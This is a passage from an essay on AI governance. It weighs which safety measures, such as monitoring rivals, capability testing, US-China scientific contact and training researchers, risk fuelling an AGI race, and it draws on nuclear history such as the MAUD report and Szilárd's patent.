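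Better information about rivals also helps. Belfield suggests watching whether leading researchers suddenly stop publishing, where countries are using large amounts of compute, and what governments are spending. If the findings are reassuring, they lower g. If not, they could start a race, but it would at least be against a real rival.

Computer security, incident reporting and ways to test present-day models are fairly safe too. Tests for dangerous abilities need more care, because a high score that alarms regulators can also attract military interest. Researchers can publish how such a test works and share the worst results privately, though this reduces outside checking. A detailed roadmap to AGI, with costs and dates, most resembles the MAUD report, and few safety projects need one.

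*携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), published on Qiushi's website, proposes that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Such projects would do little to make AGI safe, but they could introduce American and Chinese specialists to each other before a crisis, while neither government has much to lose by letting them talk.

Training people carries little risk of starting a race. Szilárd's secret patent earned him no money and didn't stop anyone, but it kept him thinking about chain reactions for five years. When he heard about fission in 1939, he knew at once that he had to find out how many neutrons it released, and he set up an experiment to look for them.
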